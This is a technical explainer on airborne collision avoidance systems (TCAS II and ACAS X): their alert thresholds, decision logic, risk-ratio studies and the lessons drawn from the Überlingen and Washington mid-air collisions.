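Two aircraft each flying at 480 knots have a relative speed of 679 knots on perpendicular tracks and 960 knots on opposite tracks. The table shows the formula's results for pairs of aircraft at flight level 350.

| Tracks and miss distance | Lowest tau, traffic advisory | Lowest tau, resolution advisory | Thresholds reached |
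|---|---|---|---|
| Right angle, 5 miles | 51 s | 52 s | Neither |
| Opposite, 5 miles | 36 s | 37 s | Traffic advisory |
| Opposite, 7 miles | 52 s | 52 s | Neither |
| Right angle, 3 miles | 29 s | 30 s | Both |
| Right angle, 2.8 miles (A and B) | 27 s | 28 s | Both |

At these speeds, aircraft separated by the 5-mile minimum do not trigger resolution advisories, but the margin for opposite tracks is less than 2 seconds. They would reach the threshold at a relative speed just above 1,000 knots. Crews of opposite-direction flights can also receive a traffic advisory about 40 seconds before they pass, even when the controller has separated them correctly. The 7-mile target in NASA's resolver would prevent these traffic advisories too.

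If authorities reduced the en route minimum to 3 miles, correctly separated aircraft crossing at right angles would reach both thresholds. IFATCA is therefore right to worry that smaller minima bring more alarms, at least for the tau test.

TCAS also has a miss-distance filter, which uses range and bearing to suppress an unnecessary resolution advisory, or end one early, when the aircraft will clearly pass well apart horizontally. Flights A and B reach the threshold 28 seconds before their closest point, but the filter might withhold the advisory because they will miss each other by 2.8 miles. The filter can do this only when the geometry is sufficiently certain, which is difficult to establish because TCAS's bearing estimates are rather poor.

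### Choosing up or down

When an aircraft becomes a threat, TCAS first chooses whether its own aircraft should climb or descend. It projects the other aircraft's path to the point where the two will be closest, then compares the vertical distance that a climb and a descent would give. It assumes that the pilot responds after five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute. Normally it chooses the direction that gives more vertical distance. However, if one direction would take the aircraft through the other's altitude, TCAS chooses the opposite direction as long as that gives enough vertical distance.

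TCAS then chooses the strength of the order. It selects the one that changes the flight path least while still giving the required vertical miss, which is 600 feet at flight level 350. On the exact collision course, telling the crew of flight A not to descend would not separate the aircraft, since both are already level at the same altitude. A climb at 1,500 feet a minute would take flight A about 735 feet above flight B by the time their paths cross, which is enough even if flight B stayed level.

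If both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate by radio. If flight A's unit detects the threat first and chooses a climb, it sends a message that limits flight B's unit to downward orders. Flight B's unit then chooses the strength of its order. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

EUROCONTROL found that in 80 per cent of encounters involving TCAS-equipped aircraft, only one of the two crews received a resolution advisory.

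TCAS rechecks the encounter every second. If the other aircraft moves the wrong way, TCAS can strengthen a climb or descent to 2,500 feet a minute or reverse its direction. If the aircraft reach the required vertical distance early, TCAS replaces the order with a weaker one, "level off". If flights A and B both responded as expected, this would happen about 19 seconds after the first order.

Once the aircraft have passed and the range is increasing, TCAS cancels the advisory and announces "clear of conflict". It gives no instructions for returning to the planned level, so the crew have to do that themselves. In this respect the advisory is like a vertical open vector. The aircraft has stayed on its horizontal route, which is one reason Katz and colleagues consider vertical manoeuvres less disruptive than turns.

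### Why TCAS has no flight plan

None of these steps uses a flight plan, a clearance or the route stored in the flight management computer. According to EUROCONTROL, TCAS is not connected to that computer and so keeps working if the computer fails. This is part of the independence that ICAO requires.

A connection to flight A's computer would also give TCAS only one of the two routes it needs, because flight B's transponder reply does not include flight B's route. Even a complete set of plans could mislead TCAS, which is most needed when an aircraft has stopped following its plan. A short-term conflict alert that relies on cleared levels has the same weakness, as when flight D's crew climbed past level 340.

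Like other state-based methods, TCAS cannot allow for a planned turn or level-off. Suppose flights A and B are on a collision course, but flight B's route turns away 4 miles before the crossing. Flight B will reach the turn 30 seconds before the predicted impact, and TCAS will order a manoeuvre 6 seconds before the turn. Planners and controllers therefore cannot count on a last-minute turn to keep two aircraft apart, even if both crews will follow their routes perfectly.

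### ACAS X and its table of costs

TCAS contains many if-then rules. Katz and colleagues explain that changing one can alter the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis. Since 2009, the FAA has funded a different approach, ACAS X. Its designers specify what they want to avoid, and a computer works out the best advisory for each situation in advance.

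They describe the problem as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. The version for airliners has these parts:

- **State:** the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are dangerously close horizontally.
- **Actions:** the resolution advisories available, or no advisory.
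- **Transitions:** the probability of each possible next state. The other aircraft may accelerate up or down at random, and the pilot may respond sooner or later.
- **Costs:** a very large cost for a collision, and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected total cost of taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing the best actions afterwards. If *c* is the immediate cost and *P* the probability of each next state *s*′, then

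$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}Q(s',a') .$$

The computer solves this equation by dynamic programming, which works backwards in time. It starts with the states at the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is certain. It then calculates the costs one time step earlier, and repeats this step until it has a cost for every combination of state and action. The aircraft carries these costs in a table.

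Suppose ACAS X assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 1 to a climb advisory. If the risk of collision is 1 in 5,000 without the advisory and 1 in 50,000 with it, the expected penalty is 2 for doing nothing and 1.2 for the climb, so ACAS X issues the advisory. If both risks are a quarter as large, the expected penalties are 0.5 and 1.05, so it issues none. Raising the penalty for an advisory reduces the number of advisories but increases the risk of collision. Designers spent 15 months adjusting such penalties and testing the results.

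Sometimes the best choice is to wait. When two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and still some way apart, the table may give no advisory until it is clearer which of them will be higher. In a simplified example from Katz and colleagues, there is also no advisory in the last moments before a collision, when neither a climb nor a descent would help.

During a flight, ACAS X can only estimate positions and speeds, so it uses a set of possible states with different weights. It looks up the penalty for each action in each state and chooses the action with the lowest weighted average. TCAS uses a single best estimate instead. ACAS X can also use ADS-B positions, which it checks against its own interrogations.

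Like TCAS, ACAS X does not have aircraft's planned trajectories. TCAS projects each aircraft's motion in a straight line, while ACAS X considers many possible motions and their probabilities. These probabilities represent how aircraft behave on average, so if flight D's crew have already programmed a level-off into their autopilot, ACAS X considers it no more likely than it would for any other aircraft in the same state.

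TCAS and ACAS X can coordinate with each other. When an ACAS X unit receives a message that rules out one direction, it adds a large penalty to every advisory in that direction. If several aircraft are a threat at once, ACAS X chooses the action whose worst result across all of them is least bad. TCAS handles such cases with additional rules. These cases are rare. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) puts simultaneous advisories against two aircraft at less than 1 per cent of all resolution advisories.

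### Versions for airliners, drones and helicopters

| Version | Intended use | Technical standard |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners, as the successor to TCAS II | 2018, updated 2023 |
| ACAS Xo | An addition to Xa for special operations, such as approaches to close parallel runways | 2018, updated 2023 |
| ACAS Xu | Drones | 2020 |
| ACAS sXu | Small drones, with a wingspan under 50 feet | 2022 |
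| ACAS Xr | Helicopters | Expected in autumn 2025 when EUROCONTROL published its guide |
| ACAS Xp | Light aircraft, using only ADS-B to track others | Possible future system |

TCAS II is suitable only for aircraft that can climb at 2,500 feet a minute, which excludes many drones and light aircraft. The ACAS X versions for drones and helicopters use gentler climbs and descents, and compensate with horizontal advisories that specify a rate of turn. Researchers have also tried speed changes for aircraft that can hover, but found little benefit so close to a collision.

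Horizontal advisories need a separate table. Its states include the range, the bearing, the relative heading, both speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are dangerously close vertically. Coordination is also harder than in the vertical direction, where one aircraft can always go up and the other down. Two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn right or both turn left, while an overtaking aircraft and the one it is passing should turn opposite ways. For crossing tracks like those of flights A and B, the best combination is less clear. ACAS Xu therefore uses another precomputed table to choose the message it sends to the other aircraft.

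Regulators have approved ACAS Xa in principle, but airlines have been slow to adopt it. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* brought ACAS Xa and Xo into the international standards from 3 November 2022. Since 10 March 2025, European rules have allowed airliners to carry ACAS Xa instead of TCAS II version 7.1. A month later, EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe. Some components still needed regulatory approval, and it was uncertain when manufacturers would offer the equipment.

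The United States had a similar gap between setting a standard and certifying equipment. The FAA's equipment standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020, and the agency stopped accepting new applications for TCAS II equipment in March 2022. Undated FAA slides written after that change record no ACAS Xa certifications.

The February text of the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, would have the FAA set up a committee to recommend how to require ACAS Xa on selected aircraft. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section* identifies these as aircraft that must now carry TCAS. The FAA committee would consider deadlines for equipping new aircraft, refitting existing ones, and certifying ACAS Xa. The certification deadline suggests that ACAS Xa had yet to be certified, and TCAS II, which at least 25,000 aircraft carry, remained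 the system to plan for in early 2026.

Unmanned Airspace reported that new FAA equipment standards for drones took effect on 26 February 2026, including standards for a class of airborne radar designed to support ACAS Xu. Such radar matters because many light aircraft and gliders have no transponder to interrogate. In Europe, neither drone version of ACAS X had approval when EUROCONTROL published its guide in April 2025.

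In January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. Katz and colleagues say TCAS worked as designed, and they see the accident as a reason to extend protection to helicopters through ACAS Xr.

### The risk ratio

Engineers judge these systems by how many near mid-air collisions they prevent. A near mid-air collision is an encounter in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and, at the same moment, within 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten would be an actual collision. The risk ratio is

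$$R = \frac{\text{probability of a near mid-air collision with the system}}{\text{probability without it}} .$$

A ratio of 5 per cent means that one near mid-air collision occurs with the system for every twenty that would occur without it. Some of these are encounters the system failed to resolve. Others are induced, meaning that the aircraft would have passed safely if the system had done nothing.

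| Source | Equipment | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | TCAS on one aircraft | About 12.5% |
| Katz and colleagues | TCAS on both, with both crews responding | About 1.6% |
| EUROCONTROL | TCAS, all encounters | About 4.9% |
| EUROCONTROL | ACAS Xa, all encounters | 3.7% to 4.2% |
| EUROCONTROL | Either system, on both aircraft | Under 0.2% |

The figures from Katz and colleagues come from earlier modelling. EUROCONTROL's results are based on a standard pilot who follows every order with the delay and acceleration that TCAS is designed for. For later orders in the same encounter, the pilot reacts within two and a half seconds and manoeuvres more sharply.

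Real pilots often respond differently, and a few seconds matter. On the collision course, flight A's crew would gain about 735 feet by responding after 5 seconds, but only 485 feet if they took 15. That is less than the 600 feet TCAS aims for, although flight B's manoeuvre might still make up the difference.

EUROCONTROL also tested encounters in which both aircraft had a collision avoidance system but one pilot ignored it. The remaining risk was up to 47 per cent lower with ACAS Xa than with TCAS. This matters more than the smaller gain when pilots respond perfectly, because crews do not always follow the system's instructions. For the same reason, EUROCONTROL points out that better pilot responses could improve safety more than further software changes.

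Most of the remaining risk in the simulations comes from encounters with unequipped aircraft. The simulated traffic, equivalent to more than 1,000 years of flying, produced 3,835 near mid-air collisions without any system. About 2,280 were between aircraft that could both have carried a system, and equipping both left only about 4 of these. If the two totals are on the same scale, TCAS left about 184 of the other 1,555, or 12 per cent. This is close to the 12.5 per cent from Katz and colleagues for one equipped aircraft.

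The results for two equipped aircraft agree less well, at 1.6 per cent in one study and under 0.2 per cent in the other. The studies used different encounters and may have treated measurement errors differently. A risk ratio therefore describes a system in a particular set of encounters, so engineers cannot simply apply it to new traffic.

Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, ACAS Xa induced more near mid-air collisions than TCAS when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. The excess came from encounters in which one aircraft chases another vertically and ACAS Xa tells the crew to level off after passing through the other's altitude. EUROCONTROL considered the effect small compared with the overall gain and recommended accepting ACAS Xa.

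ACAS Xa also issued far fewer resolution advisories than TCAS, 638 compared with 1,624 in simulations based on real radar tracks. Orders fell by about 60 per cent in encounters with a large horizontal miss, which en route means more than 2 miles. Flights A and B, at 2.8 miles, belong to this group. But of 86 very close encounters, ACAS Xa ordered no change of flight path in 13, compared with 2 for TCAS. All 13 involved slowly converging aircraft, and the safety simulations did not show that the missing orders increased the collision risk. EUROCONTROL nevertheless advised that crews should learn to expect some close encounters without an order.

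### Encounters from yesterday's traffic

Near mid-air collisions are too rare for engineers to test a system on real examples alone. They build an encounter model, which generates large numbers of artificial encounters with the same statistical features as real ones. For its 2022 study, EUROCONTROL did this in several steps:

1. Collect more than 12 million flight hours of radar data from six European air traffic control organisations. Most came from 2015 and 2016, with one day from 2018.
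2. Find pairs of aircraft that came close. This gave about 1.6 million encounters, of which 22,876 were near enough to contribute to the safety model.
3. Where the data recorded a resolution advisory, remove its effect from the aircraft's path.
4. Count how often each combination of speed, altitude, climb and other features occurred, and draw new encounters from those counts.
5. Make the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally, so that any of these encounters could become a near mid-air collision if the aircraft were also close vertically.

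The researchers then simulated the encounters with TCAS and with ACAS Xa. The safety tests took about three months on distributed computers.

In such a model, airliners follow current airways and cruising levels and turn when today's controllers tell them to. Katz and colleagues explain that models of controlled traffic generate both aircraft's paths together, because a controller's instructions to one crew often depend on what the other aircraft is doing. Designers also use encounter data to tune the costs in ACAS X, so today's traffic affects the system itself as well as its test results.

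EUROCONTROL did not include future changes to traffic or procedures in its model. Traffic had already changed since the earlier European models, which were more than a decade old. The Maastricht control centre reported that conflict probes now helped resolve conflicts earlier and that short-term conflict alerts had become more effective. Direct routes had also replaced many fixed crossing points. The centre's system now stored close to 9,000 navigation points, up from about 2,000 ten years earlier.

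A change in planning can make the old risk ratio wrong even if it improves safety. Suppose that, without collision avoidance, the traffic in some region would produce 100 near mid-air collisions over a long period. Ninety are simple crossings, of which TCAS leaves 2 per cent, and ten are difficult vertical encounters, of which it leaves 30 per cent. The expected number that remain is

$$90\times0.02+10\times0.30 = 4.8,$$

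a risk ratio of 4.8 per cent. Better planning then removes 60 of the simple crossings but none of the difficult encounters. The number without TCAS falls from 100 to 40, but the number with TCAS falls only from 4.8 to 3.6. The risk ratio has risen to 9 per cent, although TCAS has not changed. Anyone who multiplied 40 by the old ratio would expect 1.9 near mid-air collisions, about half the correct figure.

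A new planning system, or software that resolves conflicts in place of controllers, therefore needs a new encounter model and a new estimate. The first data may have to come from simulations because there are no radar recordings of the new traffic yet. Rare events are also a problem. EUROCONTROL warns that a single type of encounter missing from the model could change the assessment of a system, and it recommends monitoring ACAS Xa throughout its working life.

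### Failures that affect both layers

It is tempting to estimate the total risk by multiplying the failure rates of separation and collision avoidance. Suppose separation fails once in 100,000 flight hours, in a way that would lead to a collision, and the on-board system fails to prevent one collision in ten. If the failures are independent, the collision rate is

$$10^{-5}\times0.1 = 10^{-6}\ \text{an hour}.$$

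Now suppose that a tenth of the separation failures have a cause that also disables collision avoidance. In those cases, the on-board system always fails. In the other nine-tenths, it still fails once in ten. The rate becomes

$$10^{-5}\times(0.1\times1+0.9\times0.1) = 1.9\times10^{-6}\ \text{an hour},$$

almost twice as high.

Shared failures also limit the benefit of a better on-board system. If engineers reduced its other failures from one in ten to one in a hundred, simple multiplication would give a tenfold improvement, to 10⁻⁷, but with the shared failures the rate would fall only to 1.09 × 10⁻⁶. Almost all the remaining collisions would come from the shared cause, so removing it would help far more than improving the avoidance logic again.

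The one-tenth figure is only an illustration, but TCAS and controllers' radar do share a component, the transponder. On 29 September 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer Legacy business jet were flying in opposite directions at the same altitude over Mato Grosso in Brazil. Both carried TCAS. The Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing, which put its own TCAS into standby and prevented the Boeing's TCAS from detecting it. The aircraft collided, and all 154 people on the Boeing died, while the Embraer was able to land. ACAS Xa now alerts the crew with a sound and a visual warning if the transponder unexpectedly goes into standby.

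## When collision avoidance contradicts the clearance or the route design

TCAS has no record of the clearance, so it can issue a climb instruction just after a controller has told the crew to descend. ICAO's procedures specify which instruction takes priority.

### Who is in charge during an advisory

Suppose the controller clears flight A down to level 340 and TCAS then orders it to climb. The crew must:

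1. Follow the resolution advisory at once, despite the clearance, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.
2. Tell the controller as soon as their workload allows, using the words "TCAS RA".
3. Change the flight path no more than the advisory requires.
4. Return promptly to the clearance when TCAS announces "clear of conflict", and report that they are doing so.

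The exception in the first rule is narrow. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that EUROCONTROL puts resolution advisories ahead of everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

Once flight A leaves its clearance, or its crew report the advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from aircraft that the manoeuvre directly affects. The controller may still tell the crew about other traffic but must not try to change flight A's path. The controller becomes responsible again on acknowledging the crew's report that flight A is back on its clearance. If flight A is still returning to its clearance, the controller can resume responsibility sooner by issuing a new one, which the crew must acknowledge.

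The controller's responsibility can therefore end before the controller finds out. Flight A leaves its clearance as soon as it starts to climb, but the crew's report may come many seconds later. Until then, the controller may keep giving instructions based on the old plan.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

The priorities were much less clear when a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the events in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The encounter closely resembled that of flights A and B, with both aircraft flying level at flight level 360 on tracks that crossed at a right angle.

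Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace. Two were on the night shift, but one went to rest at about 21:15 UTC, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the system, so the radar ran in a reduced mode. The separation minimum had gone up from 5 miles to 7, and the short-term conflict alert no longer appeared on the screen. The main telephone lines were off and the backup line was faulty.

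The remaining controller approved the Boeing's climb to level 360 at 21:26:36. The Tupolev was already at that level when its crew called him at 21:30:11. He then had more than five minutes to separate the two aircraft, enough for a small turn or an unhurried change of level. But he was also using a second workstation and another frequency to handle a delayed Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen, and he kept trying to telephone the airport there.

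| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | A conflict alert warns a controller in Karlsruhe, who tries to phone Zurich but cannot get through. |
| 21:34:42 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory. The Tupolev's crew have been discussing the Boeing on their display for more than a minute. |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to level 350. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Tupolev's crew begin to descend. The aircraft are now less than 7 miles apart. |
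| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction. He then places the Boeing at the Tupolev's two o'clock, although it is on the left. |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear them. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

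TCAS issued traffic advisories 50 seconds before the collision and resolution advisories 36 seconds before it, almost exactly when its thresholds should trigger them for flights A and B on a collision course. The equipment worked, and the two units issued resolution advisories in opposite directions, as they should.

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out twice that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU believed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. They had already settled on a descent, and the controller's second instruction seemed to confirm it. Their operations manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a resolution advisory, but its description of TCAS gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions.

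Both aircraft had descended 1,110 feet when they collided. If the Tupolev had stayed level while the Boeing descended, they would have passed more than 1,000 feet apart. The controller's instruction for the Tupolev to descend came late, but it would also have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level.

The BFU named the controller's late detection and the descent against the advisory as the immediate causes. It also blamed the staffing in Zurich and incomplete, partly contradictory international rules. In October 2002, it had already recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after it. ICAO's procedures now explicitly give the advisory priority. The BFU later recommended that Zurich keep at least two controllers on active duty at all times.

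The software changed too. The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse an order, but it could fail to do so when two aircraft descended together at nearly the same altitude. Version 7.1 is better at detecting that one aircraft is not following its order, and can then reverse the other aircraft's order. It also replaced the ambiguous instruction "adjust vertical speed" with "level off". A reversal is still much worse than both crews following their original orders, because the crew that obeyed must change direction with only seconds left.

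### Showing advisories to controllers

The Boeing's crew reported their resolution advisory 23 seconds after receiving it, because the captain was flying alone while the copilot was out of his seat, and the frequency was then busy with the controller's instructions to the Tupolev. An automatic message would have avoided this delay. Transponders can already send details of a resolution advisory to the ground, but in 2004 the BFU noted that controllers in some parts of the world did not receive them. Some control centres have since begun to display them.

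The main argument for such a display is that a controller who sees an advisory can immediately stop giving instructions. At Überlingen, a display could not have prevented the controller's first instruction to descend, which ended at about the moment the advisories began. But he repeated the instruction seven seconds later, and a prompt warning might have stopped him from doing so.

The message may not arrive promptly, because a rotating radar receives it only when its beam next sweeps past the aircraft, which can take several seconds. The message also shows what TCAS has ordered, but not whether the crew are obeying. Under ICAO's rules, the controller remains responsible until the aircraft leaves its clearance or the crew report the advisory. If the controller stopped giving instructions as soon as the message appeared, an aircraft still following its clearance might be left without help,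 but further instructions might contradict TCAS. Many advisories also require little or no departure from the clearance, so displaying them would give controllers more alerts to interpret.

On balance, the display is worth having if the rules define what a controller must do when an advisory appears. Without such a rule, controllers would get information earlier but be unsure who was in charge.

### How often crews comply

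Outsiders cannot easily check how often crews follow resolution advisories. Flight recorders capture the order and the response, but airlines treat these data as proprietary. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, describes the problem in the United States, where only airlines in a particular data-sharing programme could see the combined records. (Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates US air accidents, and DCA is the code for Washington's Reagan National airport.)

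Between April 2023 and March 2025, ground receivers recorded an average of about 15 TCAS resolution advisories a month within 10 miles of Reagan National. This figure doesn't measure how often crews obeyed them. To measure that, analysts would have to match each advisory with the aircraft's vertical path and decide how late or gentle a response must be to count as a failure to comply.

Even occasional failures matter. Suppose that TCAS on one aircraft leaves 12.5 per cent of the collision risk when its crew respond, and that the crew ignore it in a fraction *q* of encounters, which leaves the full risk in those cases. The remaining risk is

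$$R = 0.125(1-q)+q .$$

If crews ignore one advisory in ten, *R* rises to 21 per cent, a relative increase of 70 per cent. The calculation assumes that crews who ignore an advisory continue flying as before. A manoeuvre in the wrong direction can be worse than no response, as it was at Überlingen.

### Unnecessary advisories from a correct clearance

TCAS can issue advisories even when the controller and both crews have done everything correctly. A common cause is a fast climb or descent that ends just short of another aircraft's level.

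Flight D's climb to level 340, below flight B at 350, can set off TCAS as well as the controller's short-term conflict alert. If the horizontal test is also met, flight D's unit issues a resolution advisory when the projected time to flight B's altitude falls to 35 seconds. At a steady climb of *w* feet a minute, flight D is then

$$h = \frac{35w}{60}-1000$$

feet short of its own level. If *h* is negative, flight D levels off before it meets the test. For a traffic advisory, 48 seconds replaces 35.

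| Climb rate, feet a minute | Traffic advisory: feet short of cleared level | Resolution advisory: feet short of cleared level |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 200 | None |
| 2,000 | 600 | 167 |
| 3,000 | 1,400 | 750 |
| 4,000 | 2,200 | 1,333 |

At 3,000 feet a minute, flight D covers 1,750 feet in 35 seconds, so it meets the test when it is 1,750 feet below flight B and still has 750 feet to climb. At 1,500 feet a minute, it would cover only 875 feet in that time, so it would level off 1,000 feet below flight B without triggering an order. Flight D triggers an order only if it climbs faster than about 1,700 feet a minute.

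ICAO therefore advises crews to keep their vertical speed below 1,500 feet a minute in the last 1,000 feet before their cleared level when they know of traffic at the next level. A crew climbing at 3,000 feet a minute has five seconds after entering that last 1,000 feet to start slowing down. At 4,000 feet a minute, the crew would already have received the advisory by then, so it needs to slow down earlier.

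An ordinary autopilot can make the problem worse by holding a high climb or descent rate until it is close to the selected level. It then levels off correctly, but too late to avoid the alert. Some Airbus aircraft have a function that responds to a traffic advisory by starting the level-off earlier. In the 3,000-foot case, it would have 13 seconds to reduce the rate before the resolution advisory. The function changes only the autopilot's behaviour, so TCAS can still give a warning if the crew have selected the wrong level.

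The crew must follow an advisory even when they suspect it is unnecessary, because they cannot be sure that the other aircraft is where they think it is. Flight D might have to level off several hundred feet early, and TCAS might also direct flight B to leave a level where it was safe.

Visual separation near airports also causes unwanted advisories. A controller can let one crew keep clear of another aircraft by sight, at whatever distance the crew judges safe, but TCAS cannot detect that this is happening. Katz and colleagues note that unwanted alerts have become especially frequent in busy airport areas where some traffic separates itself this way. The designers of TCAS limited these alerts by suppressing resolution advisories close to the ground, which left a gap in protection at low altitude.

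### Washington, 29 January 2025

A US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided in that gap at 8:48 p.m., half a mile from Reagan National, killing all 67 people on board both aircraft. The jet's TCAS was working but issued no command to manoeuvre.

The helicopter was following Route 4, a published helicopter route along the east bank of the Potomac with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The route ran under the approach to runway 33. According to Homendy, a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal 3-degree glidepath.

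Even that margin depended on the helicopter staying close to the bank, and the chart gave the route no side limits. A 3-degree path drops about 5 feet for every 100 feet travelled, so the whole 75 feet disappears

$$\frac{75}{\tan 3^\circ}\approx 1{,}430\ \text{feet}$$

nearer to the runway. The margin was also smaller than the altimeter errors that the rules allowed, which could add up to more than 100 feet. The helicopter's crew probably saw a reading about 100 feet too low and believed they were within the limit. They collided with the jet at 278 feet. In data from the 13 months up to the accident, 260 of 523 helicopter flights on that part of the route had exceeded the maximum altitude at some point.

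The FAA never designed the routes to keep helicopters clear of airliners, though several Army pilots told investigators they had assumed the published altitudes did so. Normal separation in that airspace was 1.5 miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically, and 500 feet is nearly seven times the vertical margin on Route 4. To apply normal separation, controllers would often have had to hold helicopters back or send airliners around for another approach. Instead, they relied on visual separation, which has no minimum distance.

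Problems with traffic flow brought more jets over the route. The tower had agreed with the approach controllers that arrivals would be 4 miles apart, but the spacing was less than that about 40 per cent of the time. To make room for departures, tower controllers asked some crews to switch from runway 1 to runway 33. For at least ten years, the approach facility had been equipped with software for timing arrivals. Its controllers were trained to use the software, but nobody had activated it.

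On the night of the accident, one controller was handling both airliners and helicopters, 12 aircraft in all during the last 90 seconds.

| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2 min | The controller tells the helicopter's crew about the jet, 6.5 miles away. The instructor pilot reports it in sight, and the controller approves visual separation. |
| About 26 s | The conflict alert activates in the tower. |
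| About 20 s | The controller asks whether the helicopter's crew have the jet in sight. |
| 19 s | TCAS gives the jet's crew a traffic advisory. |
| 17 s | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but someone on board presses a microphone key and blocks the message. |
| 6 s | The instructor asks the pilot to move left. |
| 1 s | The jet's crew see the helicopter. |

The instructor had probably picked out the wrong aircraft. Five jets were approaching from the south, and at that distance each was a point of light. Poor radio reception had also cut out the word "circling" from the controller's description of the jet's approach. Only 5 to 7 per cent of northbound arrivals used runway 33, so the instructor would have expected the traffic on his right, heading for runway 1. Moving left made sense on that assumption, but it took the helicopter towards the jet.

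Looking more carefully would not have solved the problem. When two aircraft are on a collision course, each appears almost still from the other's cockpit, and these two were surrounded by city lights. In one model of daytime encounters, with a closing speed of 120 knots, the chance of seeing the other aircraft did not reach 85 per cent until 12 seconds before a collision.

The conflict alert was also easy to discount. It could be heard during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the previous half hour, and it sounded the same however serious the conflict was. Earlier research estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of such alerts were nuisance alerts. The controller responded about six seconds after this one began, but he asked a question when he should have warned both crews and told them which way to go.

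### Why TCAS gave no order

When the traffic advisory came, the jet was about 450 feet above the ground and turning to line up with the runway. TCAS gives no resolution advisories to an aircraft descending below 900 feet. The airline had trained its crews to follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instructions, but not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. Many of its pilots did not know about the 900-foot limit.

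In NTSB simulations of newer equipment, ACAS Xa would have given the jet's crew their traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but still no resolution advisory, because the same height limit applies. Changing the software to allow resolution advisories down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 90 per cent. Fitting only the helicopter with ACAS Xr would have cut the risk by more than half.

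These are large gains for a single encounter, but the simulations do not show how many unnecessary orders crews would receive on ordinary approaches if the limit were lowered. A sudden climb there can disrupt the traffic behind and above. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA evaluate whether it can safely lower the limit and, if so, require airlines to install the change.

### Earlier warnings about Route 4

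In 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet had a near mid-air collision in almost the same place. Tower controllers formed a working group, which proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4, but the FAA did not act on the proposal. The group also asked for "hotspot" warnings on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots concerned ground movements and were not part of the chart's specification. The FAA was also supposed to review the routes every year, but could not produce any record of doing so.

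Homendy lists several sets of data that indicated the same danger. Pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airliners near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024. Radar data from 2018 to early 2025 showed 348 encounters on Routes 1 and 4 in which aircraft came within 500 feet of each other. An automated FAA system produced 874 preliminary reports of risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near mid-air collision.

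Resolution advisories were also evidence about the route. Helicopters routinely triggered them on airliners approaching the airport, but a helicopter without TCAS receives no matching alert, so its crew may never learn that it triggered one. When one helicopter operator learned that its aircraft were involved, it changed its procedures. The NTSB recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in such events. If a route keeps producing advisories in normal use, the route should be examined as well as the crews.

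FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* quotes the probable cause, which begins with the FAA's "placement of a helicopter route in close proximity to a runway approach path". The probable cause also includes the missing reviews, the failure to act on recommendations, and overreliance on visual separation.

A clear rule about whether to follow the controller or TCAS would probably have saved the aircraft at Überlingen, where each offered a workable solution but one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Such a rule could not have helped in Washington, because the jet's crew had no avoidance instruction to follow. Route 4 relied on visual separation succeeding every time, at a height where TCAS could not correct a mistake. In March 2025, the FAA removed the section of the route beside the airport from its charts.

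### Reagan National in late 2026

*A passenger jet that came too close to Trump's Marine One helicopter* (Skores, August 2026) reported that aircraft near Washington were still getting too close together after the route was removed. The Army's own investigation also found systemic failures behind the 2025 collision, according to *New Army report reveals systemic failures leading to deadly DCA mid-air collision* (Bash, 2026).

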